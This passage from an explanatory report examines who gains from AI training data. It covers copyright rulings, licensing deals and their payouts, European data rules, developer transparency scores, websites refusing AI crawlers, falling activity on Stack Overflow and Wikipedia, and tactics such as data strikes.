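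The court also distinguished ROSS's product from generative AI. Montgomery-Reeves explained that the search engine created no new expression and could only return passages from existing opinions. The argument that training is transformative relies heavily on what chatbots can write. A developer can say, for example, that a model trained on novels also drafts letters and explains tax forms, which no novel does. ROSS could not make a similar argument because its tool helped lawyers find cases, which Westlaw already did.

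The ruling is still relevant to chatbots despite this distinction. Lawyers expected parties in other AI cases to test its reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. If the test is whether the product replaces its source, a newspaper whose readers now get their news from a chatbot has a better case than a poet. But the ruling binds only federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, while most of the large lawsuits against AI developers are in California and New York.

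Advocates disagreed about the Third Circuit's ruling in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, titled his response *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance, which campaigns for wide access to written work, objected to the finding that copyright protects headnotes at all. Its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got "merger" wrong. Under this doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The objection has some force, since Westlaw's editors generally follow the language of the opinions they summarize.

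The people who wrote the headnotes gain nothing directly from the victory. Under US law, an employer normally owns what its employees write at work, so any damages will go to Thomson Reuters.

### The OpenAI cases in New York

A larger case is waiting for a decision. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a judicial panel sent a dozen similar cases to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide, without a trial, whether training is fair use. He had not ruled by 11 November, when *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) surveyed the 56 briefs outsiders had filed. The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo,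 2026).

OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works and do not reproduce them. The publishers argue that the companies copy works without a license to make competing products. Actors' and screenwriters' unions support the publishers, as does the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Library associations, Public Knowledge and Authors Alliance support the developers, so writers' groups are on both sides. OpenAI also quotes a brief from the US government. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, supported neither side.

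The existing market for licences has become evidence in the case. If developers already pay for archives, publishers can argue that unpaid training costs them sales. Bibas accepted a version of this argument in the ROSS case, counting harm to a potential market for AI training data, but Chhabria rejected it in *Kadrey*. The talent company Creative Artists Agency filed a brief that took no position on the outcome but argued that training licences are workable.

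Matthew Sag, a law professor who formally supports neither side, disagrees in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026). He argues that licensing content "at internet scale is impossible", and that licences which buy access or avoid a lawsuit do not prove that a wider market exists. News Corp's deal with OpenAI could be such a licence, since OpenAI may be paying for a steady supply of new articles and to avoid being sued. Sag also thinks judges should consider pirated sources only for their effect on the market, whereas Alsup treated Anthropic's pirated library as a separate use.

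Sag argues that individual rights are poorly suited to speculative collective harms such as market dilution. One illustrator usually can't prove that they lost a particular commission because of an image generator, even if illustrators as a group have lost thousands of commissions. Viljoen prefers collective decisions about data to individual rights because of this problem of proof. The problem is a good reason to doubt that lawsuits alone will protect illustrators, but it doesn't show that they are unharmed.

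Even if the publishers win, most people who write online will gain little. A forum answer is copyrighted as soon as its author types it, but hardly anyone registers the copyright. An American author has to register a work before suing, and has to register it early to claim the fixed damages that made *Bartz* so expensive.

### What platform users agree to

People who post on platforms usually keep their copyright but license it to the host. When Reddit began selling access to AI developers in 2024, the site's terms gave it a permanent, royalty-free licence to members' posts that it could pass on to other companies. Members could still license the same posts to someone else, but a developer that could get them from Reddit had no reason to pay the members as well.

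Hosting platforms can also change their terms. In February 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, warned that companies could be acting unfairly or deceptively if they quietly adopted looser data practices. Google, Adobe, Snap, X and Meta are among the companies that have still revised their terms, according to Jia and colleagues. The warning was about secrecy and retroactive changes, so it applies less to a platform that announces a change in clear language, even if its members have no alternative platform.

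Chatbot users have a little more control. OpenAI, for example, lets people with ordinary ChatGPT accounts turn off training on their conversations, while its business products leave customers' data out of training by default. A bank that buys 10,000 business accounts is protected automatically, but a self-employed bookkeeper with an ordinary account has to find the setting. The bank gets better terms because, like other large customers, it could take its money elsewhere.

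The licence also affects who can sue when a developer takes posts without paying. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that Anthropic had scraped its site without permission. Anthropic disputes the claims. Reddit does not own the copyright in its members' posts, so it sued on other grounds, such as breach of its terms and unjust enrichment. If Reddit wins, any money the court awards will go to Reddit.

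### Who was paid for Reddit's posts

In 2024, Google agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its members' posts. Members wrote and voted on the posts, and volunteers moderated the discussions, but the payments went to Reddit. The deal was not exclusive, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, so Reddit could sell the same posts to OpenAI a few months later.

In the documents for its stock market listing, Reddit said its data licences were worth $203 million in total, over contracts lasting two to three years. It expected to count at least $66.4 million of that as revenue in 2024. Jia and colleagues are right that Reddit passed on nothing to contributors, but their claim that it had "banked" the $203 million by early 2024 is misleading.

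Reddit let some active members and moderators buy shares at the listing price of $34. Those who bought them made a profit on the first day, when trading opened at $47. But the offer rewarded them as shareholders, and moderators who couldn't afford the shares received nothing for the same work.

Reddit also paid to run the servers and keep years of discussion in one place. The posts would have been worth much less scattered across thousands of small sites. This justifies paying Reddit, but it doesn't explain why the company should keep all of the money.

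### People described in data

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person, whoever wrote or supplied it. People can ask a company what data it holds about them, have mistakes corrected and, in some circumstances, have the data deleted.

A company also needs a legal basis for using the data. Consent is one, but AI developers mostly rely on "legitimate interests". To rely on this basis, a developer must have a lawful purpose, must need the data to achieve it, and must show that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. Anyone can object for reasons related to their own situation, and the developer must then stop using their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

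Meta used this basis in 2025 to train on the public posts of adults in the European Union. It gave Facebook and Instagram users a form for objecting and said it would honour their objections, but it included the public posts of adults who did not object. A German consumer organisation asked a court in Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused in May 2025, a few days before the training began.

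Meta also warned that it might still process information about people who had objected, or who had never used its products, if they appeared in someone else's public post. Suppose Maria fills in the objection form, but Tom posts a public photograph of them both with a caption about her new job. Tom's caption may still go into the training data, even though Maria's own posts are excluded. She can make a separate request about the photograph if she knows it exists.

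These rights are harder to exercise once a model has been trained. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man. ChatGPT had falsely said that he murdered two of his children, and had mixed this with correct details such as his home town. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be inside the model. A language model does not store Holmen's biography in a row that a company could correct and check, as it could in a database.

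In December 2024, Europe's data protection authorities said that regulators must assess each model separately to decide whether it contains personal data, including how easily someone could extract that data. This rejected the argument, which developers have sometimes made, that a finished model never contains any. The authorities also said that a regulator might order a developer to delete a model trained unlawfully. That power gives regulators far more leverage than any one person has. People receive no payment when a regulator uses it, but someone who can prove that a breach of data protection law harmed them can sue for compensation.

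The United States has no equivalent general privacy law. California lets residents ask companies to delete their data and stop selling it, but its law excludes much publicly available information, including what people have made public themselves. The largest payments have come from lawsuits over specific abuses. Jia and colleagues mention Meta's settlements of $1.4 billion over biometric data in Texas and $725 million over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data. Each settlement is larger than the total value they found in public data deals. The Texas settlement went to the state rather than to the people whose faces Meta had analysed.

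### What Europe makes developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers to summarize their training data, and the EU has a template for these summaries. Developers use it to name the main public datasets, state whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data, and identify the websites they crawled. Large developers have to list the top 10 percent of web domains by the amount of content they took from each.

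An illustrator might therefore discover that a developer had crawled a popular portfolio site. But the summary would not list individual pictures, and a small personal website would probably fall outside the top 10 percent. The EU designed the summary as an overview that protects trade secrets. It is more useful to a journalist or publishers' association asking about a whole site than to someone asking about one drawing.

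The summary also supports a European copyright rule that differs from fair use. A 2019 directive lets companies copy works for analysis if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved that right. For online material, the owner must make the reservation in a form that software can read. Developers must have a policy for respecting these reservations. The rule gives European copyright owners a clearer right to refuse than American owners have, but they must do the work of refusing.

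### How developers pay for data

When developers do pay, the method strongly affects who receives the money. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas sort deals from 2020 to 2025 into five categories by how the parties set the price. The table uses these categories.

| Pricing method | What the developer pays for | Example | Who usually receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per unit | Each book, song or minute of video | €0.30 to €2 per independent music track | A seller, who often shares it with the creator |
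| Aggregate licence | Access to a whole archive for a fixed period | At least $16 million a year from OpenAI to the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith | The archive's owner |
| Service | Labelling, cleaning or checking data | Annotation through Scale AI | The platform, which pays its annotators |
| Commission | New data made to order | Problems written by experts for Mercor | The platform, which pays its experts |
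| Open commons | Nothing | Common Crawl's free copies of web pages | Nobody |

Creators are easiest to pay when the developer buys separate items or hires people to make new ones, because the price is already set per song or per hour of work. In an archive deal, someone would have to divide a fixed fee among the writers, and the archive's owner has little reason to raise the issue. *Le Monde*, the exception in the collection, gives its journalists 25 percent of its AI deal revenue after pressure from their unions.

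Developers may also pay part of the fee in credits for their services instead of cash, as OpenAI did with News Corp. Credits are useful to a company that wants to build AI products, but they tie it more closely to the developer and would be hard to share with a reporter.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also mention the exchange of data for a free service. This exchange has no visible price, so it doesn't appear in a list of deals, although it is the only arrangement most people have with a developer.

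### What the lists of deals leave out

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compiled their list of 24 deals from public announcements, company filings and press reports. They call the picture "incomplete but representative", but nobody can know whether it is representative without seeing the private deals. Public deals may differ from private ones because companies may publicise the deals that flatter them and have to report those large enough to matter to investors.

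The list also includes several entries that are not ordinary licences, such as the *Bartz* settlement, a free collection of web data and Salesforce's purchase of a software company for about $8 billion. These entries affect the list's best-known finding, that all but seven of the deals reward only intermediaries. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas state this in their text, but their table shows only about nine deals that pay creators nothing. For about seven others, the answer is unclear, partial, variable or not applicable. The record is still poor, but the claim that most deals exclude creators is less certain than the text suggests.

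Jia and colleagues gathered 73 deals from public sources, including earlier lists, to support their proposal for a new kind of data exchange. Four are lawsuits, such as the one between *The New York Times* and OpenAI, and the status of several others is unclear. They acknowledge that the collection leans towards large, English-language and American agreements. They also knew some terms that they couldn't publish because of confidentiality.

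The $677.3 million total combines different kinds of figures. It includes one year of Google's payments to Reddit but all five years of News Corp's deal with OpenAI, which makes up more than a third of the total. Where a source gave a range, the total includes the lowest figure. It is therefore a rough minimum for 15 deals and can't be used to estimate what developers spend on data each year.

Their conclusion that creators' royalties round to almost zero needs similar care, because it compares this total with the $2,500 that one HarperCollins author receives for one book. If 1,000 authors accepted the offer, together they would receive $2.5 million, which is a thousand times as much but still less than half a percent of the total.

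The count of six revenue-sharing deals may be both too high and too low as a measure of what individuals get. Two of the six, by the AI search companies Perplexity and ProRata, share revenue with news publishers, which may not pass any of it to journalists. The count also leaves out *Le Monde* and the image library Shutterstock, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe as having a royalty fund for contributors.

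The public record cannot show how much the 57 deals with undisclosed values are worth. Secrecy also hides how long each licence lasts, whether the developer can keep using a model after it expires, and often who the developer is. It weakens authors in dealing with their own publishers too. According to press reports collected by Jia and colleagues, Cambridge University Press wrote to 20,000 authors to ask whether they wanted to take part in AI licensing, while Wiley's authors could not opt out of deals worth $44 million. An academic whose publisher never asks may not learn that it has licensed their book, and one who is owed a share of an undisclosed fee cannot check the amount.

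## Is the gap between companies and the public growing?

The financial gap between technology companies and the people who supply their data grew between 2020 and late 2026. The evidence on information, control and the ability to leave is more mixed. For example, large publishers have gained some control over who copies their websites, but people who post on someone else's website have gained very little. A gap can widen while everyone becomes better off, so growing inequality doesn't prove that the public is losing.

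### What the companies are worth

In *Data Leverage*, Vincent and colleagues noted that the five most valuable technology companies had a combined market value (share price multiplied by number of shares) of $7 trillion in August 2020. They attributed part of that value to models that use the public's data. Around 20 November 2026, the top five were worth about $17.5 trillion, according to figures in a Russian news report, Николаев (2026), *Nvidia покинула топ-3 самых крупных компаний*. A Reuters story in Al Bayan, *«إنفيديا» تتراجع إلى رابع أكبر شركة في العالم في القيمة السوقية* (2026), gives higher values for four of the five, which would bring the total to about $18.3 trillion. By either total, the top five were worth at least two and a half times as much as in 2020, while average hourly pay in the United States rose by less than a third.

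Much of that growth has little to do with the public's data. Apple, the most valuable of the five, earns most of its money from phones, and investors consider it less exposed to AI than the others. Nvidia, which was not in the top five in 2020, sells chips. Other companies' shares also rose. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, more than doubled between August 2020 and November 2026, although the technology companies make up a large part of it. So the figures partly reflect a gap between people who own shares and people who don't. The richest tenth of US households own more than four fifths of the shares that households hold, according to the Federal Reserve.

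Market values also change quickly. Nvidia's shares fell 29 percent between early October and 12 November 2026, erasing about $1.6 trillion (Thoelcke, *Nvidia Lost the World's Most Valuable Company Title*, 2026). That is almost a quarter of what all five companies were worth in August 2020. The shares fell further before partly recovering. Белкин, in *Nvidia опустилась в рейтинге самых дорогих компаний мира* (2026), put the company's value at $3.61 trillion on 25 November. The fall narrowed the gap on paper, but the money shareholders lost did not go to data producers. A longer fall could still reverse the growth since 2020.

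### Revenue and profit

Anthropic and OpenAI depend much more directly on training data than Apple does, and their revenue has grown very fast. The table shows their results for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's figures come from a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026), and OpenAI's come from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

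| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Compared with a year earlier | About 12 times as much | Almost 3 times as much |
| Operating loss | $567 million | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | 3 cents | $1.09 |

Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion was much larger than its operating loss, but most of the net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. The operating loss better shows whether customers pay enough to cover the company's operating costs.

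The answer depends on whether the gap is measured by revenue, profit or market value. Suppose a chatbot subscriber pays $20 a month and the developer spends $25 on that subscriber. Each new subscriber adds $20 to monthly revenue and $5 to the monthly loss. Investors may still pay a high price for the company if they expect the monthly cost per subscriber to fall to $10, because market value depends on expected future profits.

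The losses are good evidence that these developers have not yet made large profits from the public's data. They also mean that investors pay for part of what subscribers receive. But the $25 goes to chipmakers, cloud companies, electricity suppliers and engineers, so a developer can lose money while its suppliers become rich. Very little of it goes to the people who wrote the training data. Anthropic's entire $1.5 billion settlement with book copyright holders equals about eight days of its revenue at the third-quarter rate.

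### What users gain

Company accounts leave out most of what people gain from free services. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) asked Americans whether they would give up a service for a given sum. The typical person wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year, $8,400 for email and $3,600 for online maps. Most of these choices were hypothetical, but some participants in the Facebook experiments had to leave the site to be paid. In 2016, the typical user wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month.

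Collis and Brynjolfsson later applied the method to generative AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). They estimated that users in the United States would have needed to be paid an average of $98 a month to give it up, or about $97 billion in total for 2024. OpenAI's reported worldwide revenue that year was about $3.7 billion. If the estimate is even roughly right, users gained far more from generative AI than its developers earned.

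This is the best evidence against the claim that technology companies take all the gains. But the sum a person would accept to leave a platform also depends on what everyone else does. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) found that college students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks if their fellow students stayed. They would have paid $28 for everyone to leave, themselves included. Standard estimates would count the $59 as a benefit, even though many users would prefer a world without the product. This is probably less of a problem for chatbots, which are useful even to someone whose friends don't use them. Fear of falling behind colleagues who use them could still raise the sum people would accept to give them up.

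An average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. An illustrator who values AI tools at $98 a month gains $1,176 a year from them, but is still $8,824 a year worse off if image generators have cost them $10,000 a year in commissions. Most users have lost no income to AI, so the public as a whole may be better off even though the gap in wealth has grown.

### What developers disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. The average score was 37 in the first edition (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*). It rose to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in the latest edition (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

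Much of the rise and fall in these averages comes from changes in method. In 2023 the researchers gathered the information themselves. In 2024 they invited companies to submit reports, and each company revealed previously unpublished information relevant to 16.6 questions on average. For 2025 they rewrote the questionnaire and made many questions stricter. For example, a company could no longer get a point for describing a model's abilities in vague terms. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and the list of companies changed too. The fall from 58 to 41 therefore doesn't measure how much more secretive any company became.

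According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that submitted reports fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. The researchers contacted more companies in 2025, including some that had never taken part, but Anthropic and Mistral both submitted reports in 2024 and not in 2025.

A company also earns as much credit in the total score for publishing an organisation chart as for naming its licensed data sources. The questions on training data matter more to data producers, and scores on these are especially low. In 2023, no company scored a point for disclosing who created its data or whether that data was under copyright. In 2025, companies averaged 31 percent for disclosing how they acquired data and 15 percent for disclosing what the data contained. OpenAI met one of the 12 criteria on acquiring data, Anthropic three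 and Google four. Only IBM named the licensed sources it used, although the press had widely covered other companies' deals.

IBM met all 12, so a developer can disclose this information and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, whose lawyers may want to know where the data came from. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from disclosing their sources, since doing so may help people sue them. If so, authors' lawsuits have given developers a reason to tell authors less about the data they use.

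The index shows that disclosure about training data remains poor, though not that it has become worse since 2023. Meanwhile, a company that receives millions of conversations a day knows much more about its users than it did before it had a chatbot, so the gap in information has probably grown. The 2025 scores cover models that were current in May of that year, before the European Union's disclosure rules applied, so a later edition may show some improvement.

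### Websites that refuse crawlers

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined whether websites were trying to keep AI crawlers out. It covered 14,000 web domains that had supplied pages to three widely used training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 4,000 were the largest sources in those datasets, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. The study used an internet archive to track changes in each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

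In April 2023, less than 3 percent of the text from the largest sources came from sites whose robots.txt files fully refused an AI-related crawler. A year later the figure was between 20 and 33 percent, depending on the dataset. For the datasets as a whole, it was 5 to 7 percent. The share rose most for news sites, from 3 percent of their text to nearly 45 percent. Sites also refused some developers' crawlers more than others. Among C4's largest sources, those refusing OpenAI's crawlers supplied 25.9 percent of the text, compared with 13.3 percent for Anthropic's and 4.1 percent for Meta's.

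The study is strong evidence that many site owners wanted to refuse crawlers, but much weaker evidence that they succeeded. A site counted as restricted if it fully refused even one of the crawlers in the study, so a newspaper that kept out OpenAI and admitted everyone else would count. A robots.txt file is also only a request, with no legal force of its own. C4 dates from a crawl in April 2019, and refusing crawlers in 2024 did not remove a site's pages from the copies that developers already had.

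Later research found that refusals kept increasing. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) checked the million most popular websites in August and September 2025. It found that 10.6 percent refused OpenAI's main crawler, 9.1 percent refused Anthropic's and 8.9 percent refused Google's AI crawler. These figures are lower than those for C4's largest sources partly because they count websites instead of text, so a small blog counts as much as a newspaper. Only 4 percent of the sites refused Google's ordinary search crawler, and that share had barely changed since 2023. Site owners increasingly refuse AI crawlers in particular, while most still want readers to find them through search.

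The increase in sites refusing AI crawlers may have slowed. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes a study of popular sites in which refusals surged early and then grew more slowly, while a small but increasing number of sites invited AI crawlers in. It also describes a study that tested crawlers on the researchers' own servers and found that some kinds obeyed robots.txt more than others. News organisations are among the most active in refusing. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites kept updating their lists of unwelcome crawlers between September 2023 and May 2025. Both these sites and sites that spread misinformation sometimes actively blocked AI crawlers rather than just asking them to stay away.

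Blocking AI crawlers is most useful to companies that have content to sell. Some news sites block every popular AI crawler except the one whose developer has a licence. If a forum's owner blocks crawlers and then sells access, the platform takes control from the AI developer, but the person who wrote the posts has no more control than before.

Websites that refuse crawlers can also strengthen the largest developers, which already have old copies of web pages and can pay for licences. Common Crawl is a non-profit that gives away copies of web pages. Sites that refused its crawler supplied 13.3 percent of the text from the largest sources in C4, a training dataset, and sites that refused Anthropic's crawler supplied the same share. Longpre and colleagues warn that restricting access to the web will affect academic and non-commercial researchers too.

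### Data from chats, agents and offices

Robots.txt has no effect on data that developers collect through their own products. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six US developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default and only some let users opt out. Even where users can opt out, the developer designs the setting, chooses its default and can change both.

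AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a trip or repairing a program, produce a more detailed record. It can include each page the agent opened, each button it clicked, its mistakes and a person's corrections. The record also shows how a programmer produced a program, which the finished program on a public website does not show. An agent that answers email may also read messages from people who have never used it and were never asked for permission.

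Employers can create similar records of their workers. Suppose an insurance company records its clerks' screens, clicks and keystrokes, and an AI developer uses the recordings to train an agent to process claims. The clerks can negotiate with their employer, perhaps through a union. But they may lose their jobs if they refuse to be recorded, and may help automate those jobs if they agree.

Wan and colleagues observe that new training methods are shifting developers' attention away from internet text. If this continues, refusing crawlers will matter less even as more sites learn to do it. Control over data has become more uneven. Publishers with valuable new material have more control than they had in 2022, but individuals increasingly supply data through products whose owners write the rules. Without a good measure of how much each source contributes to a model, it is hard to tell how far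 this shift has gone.

### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

How easily people can leave a company depends partly on whether they have somewhere else to go. Programmers can ask other people on Stack Overflow instead of asking a chatbot, but the number of questions asked there has fallen by more than 99 percent since 2014. Much of that decline happened before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate its effect.

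*Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) makes a better comparison, between Stack Overflow and two groups of sites: similar Russian and Chinese sites, where people had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, whose questions ChatGPT was then bad at answering. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 percent relative to those sites. Beginners and experienced users both posted less. The quality of posts did not change noticeably, though the average should have risen if only trivial questions had disappeared.

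But not every forum lost activity. *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found that visits and questions declined on Stack Overflow, especially on topics that ChatGPT handled well, but found no decline in comparable Reddit communities. One plausible explanation is that people visit Reddit partly to socialize, and a chatbot replaces that less well than it replaces answers about code.

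A programmer who asks a chatbot instead of Stack Overflow may get a faster and more polite answer. But that answer helps only one person and leaves a record with the chatbot's developer, whereas an answer on Stack Overflow helps everyone who later searches for the same problem. As new programming tools appear, a growing share of what people learn about them may exist only in these private records. Anyone who then wants to stop using chatbots will find fewer public answers.

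### Wikipedia after ChatGPT

Wikipedia has been more resilient. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) compared page views, visitors, edits and editors across 12 language editions before and after ChatGPT's release. None of the four fell, and page views and visitors rose. They rose less in languages whose speakers had access to ChatGPT, which suggests that it may have slowed Wikipedia's growth. But countries with and without access differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker than the one for Stack Overflow.

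A national or yearly average could also miss losses on particular subjects. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) compared articles that resembled what ChatGPT would write on a subject with articles that did not. Among new and popular articles, the similar ones lost more views and edits after ChatGPT's release. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views over the previous few months had been about 8 percent lower than a year earlier. It attributed the decline to the effect of AI and social media on how people look for information.

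Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer editors and donors, since people usually read Wikipedia before they contribute to it. In their paper on collective bargaining, Vincent and colleagues warn of an "ecological collapse" in shared information and, at the extreme, a "capital singularity", in which one or very few actors control most money, information and market power. Their argument is about incentives, and they did not try to measure how far the process had gone. Stack Overflow fits the warning well, but Wikipedia does not yet, perhaps because its editors care about the encyclopedia itself and don't need to wait for a reader's question.

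### Open-weight models

The best evidence that leaving has become easier comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A company that does this doesn't have to send its conversations to the developer, and the developer can't later raise the price of a downloaded copy. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), a congressional report cited Airbnb and DoorDash as examples of American companies adopting Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to customise.

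Small models can also be fairly cheap to build. IBM told Wan and colleagues that one of its small open-weight models cost about $10 million in total. OpenAI's adjusted loss in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 1,000 times that. If cheap models remain good enough for most tasks, the largest developers will struggle to charge high prices, and more of the benefit will go to users. Vincent and colleagues doubt that openness is enough, because the best closed models may keep their lead and profiting from an open model takes capital.

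Chatbots are also easier to leave than social networks, even for someone who never downloads a model. A photographer who leaves a photo-sharing site loses clients who stay there, but a bookkeeper can switch chatbots without persuading anyone else to move. The bookkeeper may lose saved conversations and have to explain the business again, but that is a much smaller setback than losing clients.

However, these choices do little for people as data producers. It has become easier to stop buying from a particular AI company, but no easier to stop supplying the industry with data, and probably harder. An illustrator can cancel a subscription to an image generator, but the model keeps what it learned from the illustrator's pictures. Open-weight models make this harder to undo, because a developer can't recall thousands of downloaded copies even if a court orders it to delete its own copy. Developers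 of open-weight models are not necessarily more open about data either. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese ones, scored 32 and 26 out of 100 on the 2025 transparency index.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The disagreement about money continues partly because nobody outside the companies knows how much they pay for data. If each developer reported its yearly payments to individuals, publishers and platforms separately, researchers could compare them with its revenue. If payments to individuals rose faster than revenue, that would be good evidence that the gap was narrowing. Estimates of what AI is worth to users would also be more useful if researchers broke them down by occupation and income and subtracted lost earnings. Readers could then see whether the illustrators and programmers whose work trained the models share in the gains.

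To track the gap in information, the transparency index could ask the same companies the same questions about data every year. To track the gap in control, developers could publish how much of each model's training data came from crawling, licences, users' conversations, agents and recordings of employees. Websites could also pool their server logs to show which crawlers ignored their requests, since a robots.txt file shows only what a site owner asked for.

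An experiment would be the best test of people's ability to leave chatbots. Researchers could pay a random group of programmers to avoid chatbots for a month, then measure how long their work took and whether they returned to public forums. If they managed almost as well without chatbots, the decline of Stack Overflow would matter less than it seems to. Repeating the experiment every year would show whether chatbots were becoming harder to leave. Researchers would also need help from the chatbots' developers to find out how many of the questions that disappeared from Stack Overflow now appear in private chats.

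## Can people gain power by withholding or redirecting their data?

People can gain influence over a company by withholding, redirecting or altering the data it depends on. This influence is called data leverage, and a credible threat can be enough to create it, as Vincent and colleagues point out in *Data Leverage*. One person acting alone may have little effect. When the journalist Kashmir Hill tried to live without the largest technology companies, she struggled for six weeks to do basic things online and the companies didn't notice, according to MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021). A large group could do more damage, because the harm to a model grows faster than the number of people who leave.

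### Strikes, poisoning and contribution

*Data Leverage* describes three tactics. In a data strike, people withhold new data or delete old data, sometimes without leaving the service. For example, an Amazon customer can keep buying things but stop rating them. In data poisoning, people supply misleading data so that models trained on it work less well. In conscious data contribution, people give their data to a competitor whose conduct they prefer. They can do this while still using the original service, because more than one company can use the same data.

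| Tactic | What it asks of participants | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Data strike | Giving up some features or using privacy tools; deletion may require a legal right | A small strike barely affects a large dataset |
| Data poisoning | Time, deception and often technical skill | The company may detect it; it may be illegal; other users can suffer |
| Conscious data contribution | Using a second service, or copying data to it | There must be a competitor with enough money and customers to use the data |

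Poisoning has the highest barriers of the three tactics. A company that detects misleading data can delete it, so the participants achieve no more than they would with a data strike. They may also have broken laws against fraud or computer misuse. If the target is a system that helps doctors or filters hate speech, poisoning could harm users who have no part in the dispute. Machine learning specialists are best able to poison data, and they already have more influence over technology than most people. Hate groups could also use any of the three tactics.

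Contributing data takes the least effort, especially where the law helps. European law gives people the right to get a copy of much of their data and move it elsewhere, and Google offers an export tool. But exported messages may include what a friend wrote, so one person's contribution can expose someone else's information.

### Simulated strikes against a film recommender

Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, tested how a strike might affect a system that recommends films. They used two sets of ratings from the website MovieLens, one with a million ratings by 6,040 people and one with 20 million ratings. For each simulated strike, they removed a random group's ratings, retrained the system and counted how many films that people had liked appeared at the top of their lists. Strikers could still use the system, but it ranked films for them by average rating instead of personal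 taste.

When the system had every rating in the smaller collection, it found 77.4 percent of the films people liked. A single list for everyone, based on average ratings, found only 1.4 percentage points fewer, and that gap is the benefit of personalisation. A strike by 30 percent of users lowered the system's score by 0.7 points, removing 50.2 percent of the benefit. In the larger collection, a strike by the same share of users removed 37.0 percent of it.

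The loss of 0.7 points is also a loss of half the benefit of personalisation. Whether that is trivial or serious depends on how much money personalisation earns. Vincent, Hecht and Sen cite an estimate that it was worth $1 billion to Netflix, so even a small decline could be expensive. They could not measure the effect on any company's revenue.

In the larger collection, the strike mostly hurt the strikers themselves. People who did not take part lost only 4.2 percent of the benefit of personalisation, compared with 25.4 percent in the smaller collection. The larger collection had 20 million ratings, so enough people with similar tastes remained for the system to learn from.

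The same study found that a boycott, in which people stop using the service altogether, was far more powerful. A boycott by 30 percent of users cut the score from 77.4 to 53.9 percent. But the researchers counted every boycotter as a complete loss, and removing 30 percent of average users would by itself reduce the score to about 54.2 percent. Almost all of the boycott's effect therefore came from lost customers, an old kind of leverage, and very little came from the missing data.

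Groups with unusual tastes could do more concentrated damage. When half the women in the smaller collection went on strike, the system found 0.38 percent fewer good films for the other women and 0.09 percent fewer for everyone else. That could drive the remaining women to a competitor, but it could also discourage women from striking, since other women would bear most of the harm.

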